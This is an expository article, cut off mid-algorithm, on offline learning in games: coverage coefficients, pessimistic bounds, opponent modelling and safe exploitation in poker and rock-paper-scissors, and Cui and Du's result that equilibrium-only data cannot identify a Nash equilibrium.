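# Coverage conditions and suboptimality bounds in offline game-theoretic learning and alignment

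## Learning a game from a fixed dataset

Offline learning is machine learning that looks for a good way to act using only existing records. The learner (the person or program that has to choose) might receive a hospital's files on past treatments or a shop's logs of which offers its customers took up, but may not try anything new. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the usual reason for this restriction is that, when patients, students or customers are part of the system, accurate simulators are hard to build and careless experiments on the real system can do harm.

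Offline game-theoretic learning is the same problem with several decision-makers, where each one's results depend on what the others choose. Its theory is mostly about coverage conditions, which state what the data must contain for learning to succeed, and suboptimality bounds, which limit how far the learned behaviour can fall short of the best. The theory also applies to language models, because aligning a model from stored human judgements is an offline problem. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat the model as a rule that turns a prompt into a response, and the dataset as pairs of responses with the preferred one labelled.

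### One decision, unequal counts

Most of the ideas already appear in a multi-armed bandit, where a single agent faces one unchanging situation. The agent picks one of a few actions, and each action gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown mean. In the example below, each reward is either 1 or 0, and the log contains 929 trials.

| Action | Trials in the log | True mean (hidden) | Average in the log | 95% interval | Coverage coefficient |
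|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.64 | 1.03 |
| B | 25 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.95 | 37 |
| C | 4 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 232 |

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an average can stray from the true mean. Write $K$ for the number of actions, $N(a)$ for the number of trials of action $a$, and $\delta$ for the risk of error that the learner accepts (here 5%). Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every true mean lies within

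$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

of the corresponding average. The margin shrinks as one over the square root of the count, so halving it takes four times as many trials. Call the lower end of the interval $L(a)$, the upper end $U(a)$, and the width $\Delta(a)=U(a)-L(a)$. For A the width is about 0.10. For C the formula gives more than the whole range of possible rewards, which is to say that four trials establish next to nothing.

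A policy is a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. With one situation, "always A" is a policy, and so is "A or B on a coin flip". The last column of the table measures how well the log covers the policy that always takes the action in that row. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines this coverage coefficient, also known as concentrability, as the smallest number $C^\pi$ such that the policy $\pi$ never takes an action more than $C^\pi$ times as often as the data source does. The table uses the observed shares of the log in place of the source's true frequencies. The coefficient's lowest value is 1, when the policy itself produced the data. It is infinite if the policy takes an action that the data source never takes.

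### Why the best average misleads

The obvious method is the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest average. Here it picks C, the worst of the three, whose expected reward per trial is 0.35 lower than B's. Such misleading averages are not rare. An action with a true mean of 0.30 wins at least three of four trials about 8% of the time, and if the log held fifty such actions, the chance of at least one doing this well would be close to 99%.

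Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the same accident can happen with datasets of any size from 500 trials up. For each size, they construct a bandit in which the best action makes up about 91% of the data, while a huge number of inferior actions share the rest and almost certainly appear at most once each. Some of those that appear once will have given a reward, so the expected loss of the greedy choice stays near 0.3 however large the dataset, even though the coverage coefficient of the best action is only 1.1.

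Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the cause spurious correlation. For any action fixed in advance, the average is correct in expectation because overestimates and underestimates cancel. But the greedy rule uses the same data to estimate and to choose, so it tends to pick an action whose average is too high. A guarantee for the greedy rule therefore has to allow for the widest interval among all the actions, since any of them might be overestimated and chosen. This means the data must cover every policy the learner could output.

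Requiring a dataset to cover every course of action is demanding when decisions come in sequence. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions at each of twenty steps, the tree has 1,048,576 paths, so for any dataset, at least one path has a coverage coefficient of a million or more.

### Choosing by the lower bound

The remedy is to rank actions by $L(a)$ instead of the average. This is called pessimism because it scores each action by its lowest plausible mean given the data. In the example, the lower bounds are 0.54 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, so the pessimistic rule picks A. A falls short of the best action by 0.05, compared with 0.35 for the action picked by the average.

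The guarantee is short enough to derive in full. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest lower bound, let $R(a)$ be the true mean of action $a$, and let $a^\dagger$ be any action at all that one would like to compete with. In the general theory $a^\dagger$ becomes the comparator policy, the yardstick for the learner's output. Provided that all the intervals hold,

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(a^\dagger)-R(\hat a) &\le R(a^\dagger)-L(\hat a)\\
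&\le R(a^\dagger)-L(a^\dagger)\\
&\le U(a^\dagger)-L(a^\dagger)=\Delta(a^\dagger).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because the true mean of $\hat a$ is at least its lower bound, the second because no action has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$, and the third because the true mean of $a^\dagger$ is at most its upper bound. The final bound depends only on the width of the interval for the comparator $a^\dagger$, so noisy averages for other actions in the log do not loosen it.

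To express this through coverage, note that an action with coefficient $C$ appears about $N/C$ times in $N$ trials. Rashidinejad and colleagues allow for bad luck in that count and arrive at a loss of at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(2K/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, once $N$ is at least $8C\log(1/\delta)$. This is what single-policy coverage buys: the data need to cover the one policy with which the learner is compared, and may be arbitrarily thin elsewhere. They also prove that for $C\ge 2$ no method can do better in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor.

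The comparator need not be the best action, and a slightly worse but much better covered one can give a tighter bound. In the example, B is the best action, but the bound measured against it is the width of B's interval, 0.62, which is close to useless. The bound measured against A is 0.10. Since A falls short of B by 0.05, the loss against B is at most 0.15, about a quarter of the direct bound. The learner does not have to know which comparator gives the tightest bound, because the derivation holds for all of them at once.

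*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) raises a serious objection to treating pessimism as simply the right answer. With the number of trials per action fixed, greedy choice, pessimism and even optimism (taking the highest upper bound) all minimise the loss on the least favourable rewards, up to logarithmic factors. This is because the least-tried action sets the worst case, and that action might be the good one. Their performance differs only on particular datasets. Pessimism does well if the dataset contains many trials of one good action, while the guarantee for greedy choice also needs many trials of all the worse actions. Optimism does best when the dataset covers the bad actions and neglects the good ones, which is less common when there are many actions. The case for pessimism therefore depends on the assumption that whoever produced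 the data took good actions reasonably often.

### Decisions in sequence

A Markov decision process models a problem with more than one situation as a set of states. In each state the agent takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The horizon is the number of steps, and the value function gives a policy's expected total reward from a given state onwards. The coverage coefficient now compares how often the policy reaches a state and takes a given action there with how often that state-action pair occurs in the data.

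The one-state result extends to problems with several steps. Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step, subtract a margin of error from every estimate, and choose the actions with the highest lowered values. The resulting policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the margins at the states and actions the optimal policy would visit, so the bound doesn't depend on any other policy. In a standard class of problems with linear structure, it matches the best achievable rate up to factors that depend on the horizon and the number of features.

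By 2021, coverage of one optimal policy was the accepted condition for a single agent to learn from a fixed dataset. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes it as arguably the weakest assumption that still permits learning the optimal value. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, describe it as both sufficient and necessary, since nobody can learn an optimal policy from data that leave it out. This coverage is enough when the number of states is small, but it may not be when the state space is so large that the learner must approximate the value function with a model. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, lists which combinations of assumptions suffice. If the model class is only known to contain the value function of a single policy, single-policy coverage is not enough, and learning can require an impractical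 amount of data.

### Adding an opponent

The simplest game is a matrix game between two players with opposite interests. The max player chooses a row and the min player simultaneously chooses a column. The entries below are the payoffs to the max player, which the max player tries to maximize and the min player tries to minimize.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Bottom** | 0.2 | 0.9 |

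A strategy is a choice of row or column, or a set of probabilities over them. Probabilities are useful in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can beat any predictable choice. The max player's strategy is $\mu$, the min player's is $\nu$, and the expected payoff is $V(\mu,\nu)$. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the other player. The max player's best response to Right is Bottom, which earns 0.9, and the best response to Left is Top, which earns 0.5.

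A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Here the pair is Top and Left. If the max player switches to Bottom, their payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the min player switches to Right, they concede 0.8 instead of 0.5. The payoff at equilibrium, 0.5, is the value of the game, $V^*$.

Since most strategy pairs are not equilibria, one needs a measure of how far off they are. Cui and Du use the duality gap,

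$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu'}V(\mu',\nu)-\min_{\nu'}V(\mu,\nu'),$$

which is what the max player could get against $\nu$, minus what the min player could hold $\mu$ to. Take Bottom and Right. The payoff of 0.9 is the best in the table for the max player, and yet the pair is a poor solution of the game. The max player could get 0.9 against Right, the min player could hold Bottom to 0.2, and the gap is 0.7.

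Adding and subtracting the value of the game, 0.5, splits the gap into the exploitability of each player's strategy. Bottom earns 0.2 against its worst opponent, 0.3 less than equilibrium play would secure, so its exploitability is 0.3. The min player can lose up to 0.9 by playing Right, which gives Right an exploitability of 0.4. The two add up to a gap of 0.7. Neither can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when both strategies are unexploitable, as Top and Left are. A max player who mixes Top and Bottom evenly would earn 0.35 against Left and 0.85 against Right, for an exploitability of 0.15.

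A Markov game extends the matrix game from one state and one step to many, as a Markov decision process extends the bandit. In each state, both players act at once, and their actions determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Play continues up to the horizon. The value function $V_h^{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is the max player's expected total reward from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards when the players follow $\mu$ and $\nu$. If one player's strategy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whose optimal policy is the best response. The duality gap is defined as before, evaluated at the starting state, and the coverage coefficient is now defined over triples of a state and two actions.

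Suppose two equilibrium players produce the dataset for the matrix above by playing Top against Left for a thousand rounds, each paying 0.5. The coverage coefficient of the equilibrium is 1, the best possible. That would be enough for a single agent, because pessimism steers it away from actions it knows nothing about. In a game, however, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium only if neither player would gain by deviating, and a dataset of equilibrium play may contain no deviations. Here, how safe Top is for the max player depends on the payoff of Top against Right, and whether Left is safe for the min player depends on the payoff of Bottom against Left. The dataset includes neither payoff. Cui and Du proved in 2022 that data on the equilibrium alone are not enough, and Huang and colleagues later found the same obstacle in aligning language models when preferences form a game.

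## Why a best response to an estimated opponent can fail against the true one

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy is safe, but may win little from a weak opponent. Poker researchers have tried to win more by estimating an opponent's strategy from records of past hands and playing a best response to the estimate, an approach called opponent modelling. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested how well this works in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

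They typically recorded five million hands of a program's play. They shrank the game from about $10^{18}$ states to about 6.5 billion by treating similar hands as identical, then counted how often the program folded, called or raised in each situation. Where they had never seen it act, they assumed it would call. They computed a best response to these frequencies for each of seven programs, then played each response against its target, the other six programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table gives results for four of the seven targets in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

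| Program modelled | Near-equilibrium play against it | Best response against it | Best response against the other seven (average) | Restricted response against it | Restricted response against the other seven (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| A60 | 93 | 2170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |

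(The last two columns show a safer method, explained later in this section.) The best response to A60 wins 23 times as much from A60 as near-equilibrium play does, but loses heavily to every other opponent. A60 is a very weak program, but it beats all six responses built for other opponents. Even a small error in the opponent model reduces winnings substantially. S1239 and S1399 differ only in how long the same equilibrium algorithm ran, but the response built for S1399 wins 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the response built for S1239 itself.

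### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

The same failure occurs in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose the true opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The learner has seen ten rounds, in which the opponent played rock four times and paper and scissors three times each, so it estimates the probabilities as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

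| Learner's strategy | Value according to the estimate | Value against the true opponent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.1 | −1 |
| Paper | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Scissors | −0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so its expected payoff is the opponent's probability of playing rock minus the probability of playing scissors. Against the estimated opponent this payoff is +0.1, which makes paper the best response. Against the true opponent it is −0.1, and an opponent who adapts can win 1 per round by always playing scissors. Equilibrium play, which chooses each action with probability 1/3, guarantees an expected payoff of 0.

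This sample is not unusual. Paper looks better than rock whenever scissors make up less than a third of the sample. This happens in 38% of ten-round samples from this opponent and in about 9% of hundred-round samples.

### Three causes of failure

In this example the learner misestimates the opponent's strategy. More observations of the same opponent would correct the mistake.

The learner can also misestimate the payoffs. The rules fix them in poker and rock-paper-scissors, but in many offline problems they have to be estimated from the data. Suppose the learner knows the opponent's true probabilities but not the payoffs, which vary from round to round. If the average payoff in the few recorded rounds of scissors against paper were 1.5 instead of 1, scissors would seem to be worth $0.3\times1.5-0.3=+0.15$. The learner would choose it over rock, which is worth +0.1, and would earn 0 on average.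 Such errors are most likely where data are scarce. If a pair of actions never occurs in the data, its payoff could be anything, and Cui and Du's 2022 theorem depends on this case.

Finally, the opponent may change strategy in response. More records of past play don't help with this, because they describe a strategy the opponent has since dropped. For example, an old method called fictitious play counts the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to their frequencies. McCracken and Bowling (2004) point out in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that an opponent who knows this can predict the next action and play whatever beats it.

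### A bound on the loss from estimation

One bound covers errors in both the opponent's strategy and the payoffs. Let $\nu$ be the opponent's true strategy and $\hat\nu$ the estimate, and let $\hat V$ be the value computed from estimated payoffs. Let $e$ be the largest error in estimated value over all of the learner's own strategies:

$$e=\max_{\mu}\left|\hat V(\mu,\hat\nu)-V(\mu,\nu)\right|.$$

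The learner plays $\hat\mu$, the strategy with the highest estimated value. Let $\mu^*$ be the best response to the true opponent. Adding and subtracting the estimated values gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(\mu^*,\nu)-V(\hat\mu,\nu)={}&\left[V(\mu^*,\nu)-\hat V(\mu^*,\hat\nu)\right]\\
&+\left[\hat V(\mu^*,\hat\nu)-\hat V(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\right]\\
&+\left[\hat V(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)-V(\hat\mu,\nu)\right]\\
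\le{}& e+0+e=2e.
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because $\hat\mu$ has the highest estimated value, and each of the others is at most $e$. In the example the brackets are 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, so the loss is 0.2. The largest error is the 0.2 for paper, so the bound is 0.4. The bound has a factor of two because the learner may both overrate the strategy it picks and underrate the best one.

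When payoffs lie between −1 and 1 in a matrix game, the error splits by cause:

$$e\le \max_{a,b}\left|\hat r(a,b)-r(a,b)\right|+\sum_b\left|\hat\nu(b)-\nu(b)\right|,$$

where $r(a,b)$ is the true payoff when the learner plays $a$ and the opponent plays $b$, and $\hat r(a,b)$ is its estimate. The example has no payoff error, and the opponent's probabilities are off by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to exactly the 0.2 error for paper.

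The bound is demanding because $e$ ranges over every strategy the learner might choose, as in the greedy rule's guarantee for the bandit. This is not much of a problem in a one-shot game with known payoffs, since how often the opponent plays each action determines the value of every strategy. It is a problem in poker, where the records include the opponent's reply to a large raise only if somebody made one. A new strategy can therefore lead to situations where the model of the opponent is not based on data.

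The bound also assumes that the opponent keeps playing $\nu$. With a perfect model, $e$ is zero and the learner correctly chooses rock, but always playing rock still loses 1 per round to an opponent who switches to paper. How much the learner can lose to an opponent who changes depends on the exploitability of the learner's strategy, which accurate estimates do not bound.

### Why the errors tend to be favourable

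A best response to an estimated opponent, like the greedy rule in the bandit, tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated. Paper has the highest estimated value here only because its estimate is 0.2 too high.

No strategy can win on average against an opponent who plays each of three actions with probability one third. But ten rounds don't divide evenly among three actions, so in any ten-round sample at least one action has an estimated value of +0.1 or more. The learner therefore always finds a weakness that doesn't exist and overestimates what it can win by exploiting it. Training a language model to maximise an estimate of people's preferences is subject to the same bias towards overestimates.

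### Limiting the worst case

A learner can use a doubtful model of its opponent and still limit how much it loses if the model is wrong. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, plays the ε-safe strategy that does best according to the model and adjusts ε after every round. It adds a small amount to ε ($1/t$ in round $t$ of rock-paper-scissors) and also raises or lowers ε according to what the strategy gains or loses relative to the value of the game, so a player who is winning can take larger risks. The small additions sum to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, which is the most any opponent can win in expectation, compared with 1,000 against a fully predictable player.

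Safe Policy Selection was tested on the entrants to a rock-paper-scissors programming competition, 24 opponent modellers and one program that played at random. The random program, which was purely safe, finished only 20th of 25. With Safe Policy Selection added, 15 of the 24 modellers scored significantly higher and none scored significantly lower. The weakest, Peterbot, went from −19,674 to +101 over a whole tournament, while the score of the strongest, Iocaine Powder, barely changed. In matches that a modeller was already winning, its score fell by an average of about 4.5 points per 1,000-round match. The loss was larger in two cases, both against Peterbot, where a modeller lost half or more of its former winnings.

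Searching all ε-safe strategies is impractical in games much larger than this. For poker, Johanson and colleagues devised the restricted Nash response, which is the learner's equilibrium strategy in a modified game. In each hand of that game, the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and may play anything with probability $1-p$. With $p=0$ the restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

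For any $p$ above zero, no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than the restricted response. Suppose the restricted response has exploitability ε. Then the free part of the opponent's play holds it to exactly ε below the value of the game. Any strategy that is no more exploitable would get at least that much against the same free play. If such a strategy also did better against the model, it would do better in the modified game overall, which is impossible because the restricted response is a best response there.

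In the rock-paper-scissors example, the restricted response to the estimate is one third each for every $p$ below 5/6, because the free part of the opponent's play can cancel the supposed bias towards rock. Between 5/6 and about 0.95 it is one third rock and two thirds paper, and above that it is always paper. The mix of rock and paper has an exploitability of 1/3 and an estimated value of +0.067. The obvious alternative, playing paper with probability 1/3 and the equilibrium strategy otherwise, is just as exploitable but has an estimated value of only +0.033. Against the true opponent, both lose 0.033 per round. By the theorem, the restricted response is the best use of a given model at a given level of risk, but this does not guarantee that the model is accurate.

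In the poker experiments, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ so that each response had an exploitability of about 100. As the table shows, this reduced the winnings from A60 from 2170 to 582 but eliminated the average losses to other programs. They also tested against two competition programs that they had not used to build the responses. An adaptive player choosing among four restricted responses won more from these two programs than near-equilibrium play did, but the same player did badly when choosing among four best responses.

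### Trusting the model only where there are data

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that the restricted Nash response still relied too much on the model. Their opponent was Orange, a slightly over-aggressive program with an exploitability of only 28. As they raised $p$, winnings against the model of Orange kept rising, but winnings against Orange itself eventually fell. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising $p$ made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable, and the responses could do worse than equilibrium play.

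The source of the records mattered as much as their number. A million games of Orange against itself were useless for building a restricted Nash response, while a million of its games against Probe, a trivial program that never folds and calls or raises at random, worked much better. Self-play shows how Orange behaves in the situations it normally reaches, but a counter-strategy leads to other situations. The self-play data did not cover those, so the model fell back on its default assumption that Orange would call.

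Their solution, the data-biased response, replaces the single $p$ with a separate probability for each situation. One version sets it to

$$p(I)=p_{\max}\,\frac{n(I)}{s+n(I)},$$

where $n(I)$ is the number of times the learner has seen the opponent act in situation $I$, $s$ is a constant (1 in the experiments) and $p_{\max}$ limits trust in the model overall. With no observations the probability is zero, so the opponent in the modified game can do whatever hurts the learner most. This is pessimism applied to the opponent's behaviour. The formula also has a Bayesian justification. It gives the best worst-case result over a whole set of prior beliefs about the opponent, namely the beliefs that carry no more weight than $s$ observations in each situation (technically, independent Dirichlet priors).

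Even with $p_{\max}=1$, versions that increased their reliance on the opponent model gradually, or used it only after ten observations, did not overfit, whereas a version that relied on it fully after one observation did. Gradual reliance also made self-play data useful, though data from Probe were still better. However, it slowed exploitation, and with 100 or 1,000 recorded games the learner gained very little over equilibrium play.

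### Risking only what the opponent has given away

All of these methods risk earning less than the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, consider this the main theoretical weakness of Safe Policy Selection, which guarantees at least the value of the game only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed how to exploit opponents without this risk, at least in expectation, disproving their own earlier conjecture that it was impossible.

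The idea is to risk only what the learner has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. A mistake counts toward this gain, and is called a gift, if it does worse than a best response to one of the learner's equilibrium strategies. In the earlier matrix game, whose value is 0.5, the max player's equilibrium strategy Top earns 0.8 if the min player mistakenly plays Right, which is a gift of 0.3. This equals the exploitability of Bottom, so the max player can now risk playing Bottom once in the hope of another Right, which would earn 0.9. If the min player goes back to Left, the total over the two rounds is $0.8+0.2=1.0$, which is still twice the value of the game.

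However, some games contain no gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy earns 0 on average against every opponent, so no opponent can do worse than break even against it. A player who refuses to risk anything must therefore always play at random, even against someone who always plays rock. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm risks 7.5 points for the chance to exploit such an opponent.

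These methods also need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst-case payoff of the approximate equilibrium the player already has. This makes the method usable in larger games, but the guarantee is only as good as that starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that safety relative to an exact equilibrium is too strict a standard for large games.

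### Checking each strategy before playing it

*StratFormer* (2026), which presents a learned opponent modeller for poker, repeats the basic warning that a best response can be highly exploitable if the opponent model is wrong. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, address this by measuring each strategy's exploitability before using it.

Their program starts from equilibrium play and keeps a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action in each type of situation. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. It then models the opponent using the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium, the smallest deviation consistent with the data. Finally, it computes restricted responses for several values of $p$, finds the worst possible opponent for each response it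 considers, and rejects any response whose exploitability exceeds a fixed limit.

The final check uses the rules of the game rather than the opponent model, so a bad model can reduce the program's winnings but can't push its expected loss over the budget, even if the opponent knows the strategy and adapts to it. In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, the program won 6.2 times as much as a rule that waited for strong evidence before exploiting. When Li and Huang used the same opponent estimates to play a simple mixture of equilibrium and best response, its exploitability was 13.6 times the budget. A method that played a full best response to a cautious model lost 0.66 chips per hand against one opponent whose mistakes were small and spread over many situations.

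The budget applies to each hand, so a clever opponent could in principle win that amount every hand, whereas the gift-based methods cap the expected loss over the whole match at zero. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the program had confirmed any weakness. The check also requires known payoffs and a game small enough to search completely. A learner that estimates payoffs from a fixed dataset can't do this check exactly, because the worst opponent may choose actions the data don't cover.

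## 2022: data on the equilibrium alone are not enough

Cui and Du proved that a single unobserved pair of actions can prevent every learner from reliably finding an equilibrium, however many records there are of the rest of the game. Their example is a one-step game with two actions per player. The entries are payoffs to the max player.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | $x$ (never observed) | 0.75 |

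The dataset contains equal numbers of rounds of the other three pairs. Payoffs are deterministic, so the data reveal three of them exactly. The fourth, $x=r(a_2,b_1)$, is either 0 or 1, but the data don't show which.

If $x=0$, the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$. The max player's payoff would drop from 0.25 to 0 by switching to $a_2$, and the min player would concede 0.5 instead of 0.25 by switching to $b_2$. If $x=1$, the equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$. The max player's payoff would drop from 0.75 to 0.5 by switching to $a_1$, and the min player would concede 1 instead of 0.75 by switching to $b_1$.

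Either way, a third of the dataset is equilibrium play, so the equilibrium's coverage coefficient is 3. If a single agent's best policy had that coefficient, the agent could get arbitrarily close to that policy with enough data, but in this game more data of the same kind don't help.

### No algorithm can guarantee a gap below 0.25

Cui and Du leave the short calculation to the reader. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner's max player chooses $a_1$, and $q$ the probability that its min player chooses $b_1$.

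Suppose $x=0$. Against $q$, the max player could get at least $0.25q+0.5(1-q)$ by playing $a_1$. The min player could hold $p$ to $0.25p$ by playing $b_1$. Now suppose $x=1$. The max player could get $q+0.75(1-q)$ by playing $a_2$, and the min player could hold $p$ to $0.5p+0.75(1-p)$ by playing $b_2$. Subtracting in each case gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Gap}_{x=0} &\ge 0.5-0.25\,(p+q),\\
\mathrm{Gap}_{x=1} &\ge 0.25\,(p+q).
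\end{aligned}
$$

The two gaps sum to at least 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more. The data are identical in both games, so the learner's choice of $p$ and $q$ can't depend on which game it is in. Randomising over outputs doesn't help, because the inequalities hold for every output and therefore for the average.

A learner can achieve 0.25 by having both players mix evenly ($p=q=\tfrac12$). The deviations used above are then the best available, and both gaps are exactly 0.25. Other ways of handling the missing payoff give different results.

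| Treatment of the missing payoff | Output | Gap if $x=0$ | Gap if $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume 0 | $a_1$, $b_1$ | 0 | 0.75 |
| Assume 1 | $a_2$, $b_2$ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Pessimism for both players | $a_1$, $b_2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Assume 0.5 | $a_2$, $b_1$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mix evenly | half and half | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A learner that fills in 0 finds the equilibrium if the guess is right. If the true value is 1, the max player could get 1 by playing $a_2$ against $b_1$, while the min player could limit the payoff of $a_1$ to 0.25. The gap is then $1-0.25=0.75$.

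Under pessimism, each player assumes the value of $x$ that is worse for it. The max player takes $x$ to be 0 and chooses $a_1$, while the min player takes $x$ to be 1 and chooses $b_2$. The max player could get 0.75 against $b_2$, and the min player could hold $a_1$ to 0.25. Neither payoff depends on $x$, so the gap is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$ in both games.

Pessimism does worse than even mixing here because it maximises the payoff a player can be sure of, whereas the duality gap measures losses relative to the equilibrium of the true game. Action $a_1$ guarantees the max player 0.25, and even mixing guarantees only 0.125, but keeping the duality gap low in both games requires hedging. Assuming 0.5 happens to hedge well here, by playing the one pair missing from the data, but it is not a general remedy. A bandit learner that assumed 0.5 for untried actions would prefer an untried action whose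 true reward is 0 to a well-recorded one whose reward is 0.4.

The theorem covers a class of games and datasets in which at most one deviation from equilibrium is missing from the data and every other deviation has a coverage coefficient of at most $2A+2B$, where $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions of the max and min players. For any algorithm, this class contains a case in which the algorithm can't guarantee a gap below 0.25 with any amount of data. Cui and Du extend the example to larger games in *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?*, the version published at a conference later that year. They add rows that pay 0 against $b_1$ and $b_2$, and columns that pay 1 against $a_1$ and $a_2$, so neither player has an incentive to play the new actions. The dataset then includes every pair with at least one of the four original actions, except $(a_2,b_1)$.

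Zhong, Xiong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at about the same time in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022). They used two games, $R_1$ and $R_2$, with three actions per player. Each cell below gives the payoff in $R_1$, then in $R_2$.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.5, then 0 | −1, then 0 | 0, then −1 |
| $a_2$ | 1 in both | 0 in both | 1, then −1 |
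| $a_3$ | 0, then 1 | −1, then 1 | 0 in both |

The equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$ in $R_1$ and $(a_3,b_3)$ in $R_2$. The dataset contains only these two pairs, so it covers each game's equilibrium but no unilateral deviations from it. Both pairs have payoff 0 in both games. If the learner plays $a_i$ with probability $p_i$ and $b_j$ with probability $q_j$, its gap is $2-p_2-q_2$ in $R_1$ and $p_1+p_2+q_1+q_2$ in $R_2$. These sum to $2+p_1+q_1$, so the gap is at least 1 in one of the games, which is half the largest gap possible with payoffs between −1 and 1. Cui and Du's example is harder to dismiss because it omits one payoff out of four, while this one omits seven out of nine.

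### Unilateral coverage

The learner needs enough data to check that neither player would gain by deviating. Cui and Du call their condition unilateral concentration, and it is also known as unilateral coverage. It requires the data to cover $(\mu^*,\nu)$ for every min-player strategy $\nu$ and $(\mu,\nu^*)$ for every max-player strategy $\mu$, where $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$ is an equilibrium. Checking deterministic deviations is enough, because any other deviation is a mixture of them.

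In the matrix game from the first section, the payoffs of Top against Left, Top against Right and Bottom against Left are enough to prove that Top and Left form an equilibrium. The payoff of Bottom against Right doesn't affect the proof, since both players would have to change their actions at once to reach it.

To measure coverage in a Markov game, let $d_h^\rho(s,a,b)$ be the probability that the play behind the data is in state $s$ at step $h$ with actions $a$ and $b$. For a given equilibrium $(\mu^*,\nu^*)$, let $m_h(s,a,b)$ be the highest probability of the same event when one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other may play anything. The unilateral coefficient is

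$$
C^*=\min_{(\mu^*,\nu^*)}\;\max_{h,s,a,b}\;\frac{m_h(s,a,b)}{d_h^\rho(s,a,b)}.
$$

The outer minimum is taken over equilibria, so if a game has several, the data need to cover the deviations from only one of them. The learner does not need to know $C^*$ or which equilibrium attains it.

How much weaker unilateral coverage is than uniform coverage depends on the game. In a one-step game with ten actions per player and a deterministic equilibrium, the data must include the 19 of 100 action pairs in the equilibrium's row and column. $C^*$ is 19 if the data are spread evenly over those pairs and 100 if they are spread evenly over all pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, both players use all three actions at equilibrium, so unilateral deviations reach all nine pairs and unilateral coverage is no weaker than uniform coverage.

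### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

Cui and Du's algorithm for data with unilateral coverage, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, extends the single-agent method of working backwards with lowered values. It randomly divides $n$ recorded plays of the game into $H$ equal parts, where $H$ is the horizon, and uses each part for one step only. This keeps the estimates for one step independent of the estimates for later steps. Starting at the last step, with all later values set to 0, the algorithm does the following:

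1. It counts how often each state $s$ and pair of actions $(a,b)$ occurs in the data for step $h$. From this count, $n_h(s,a,b)$, it computes a margin of error, which Cui and Du call a bonus:

$$
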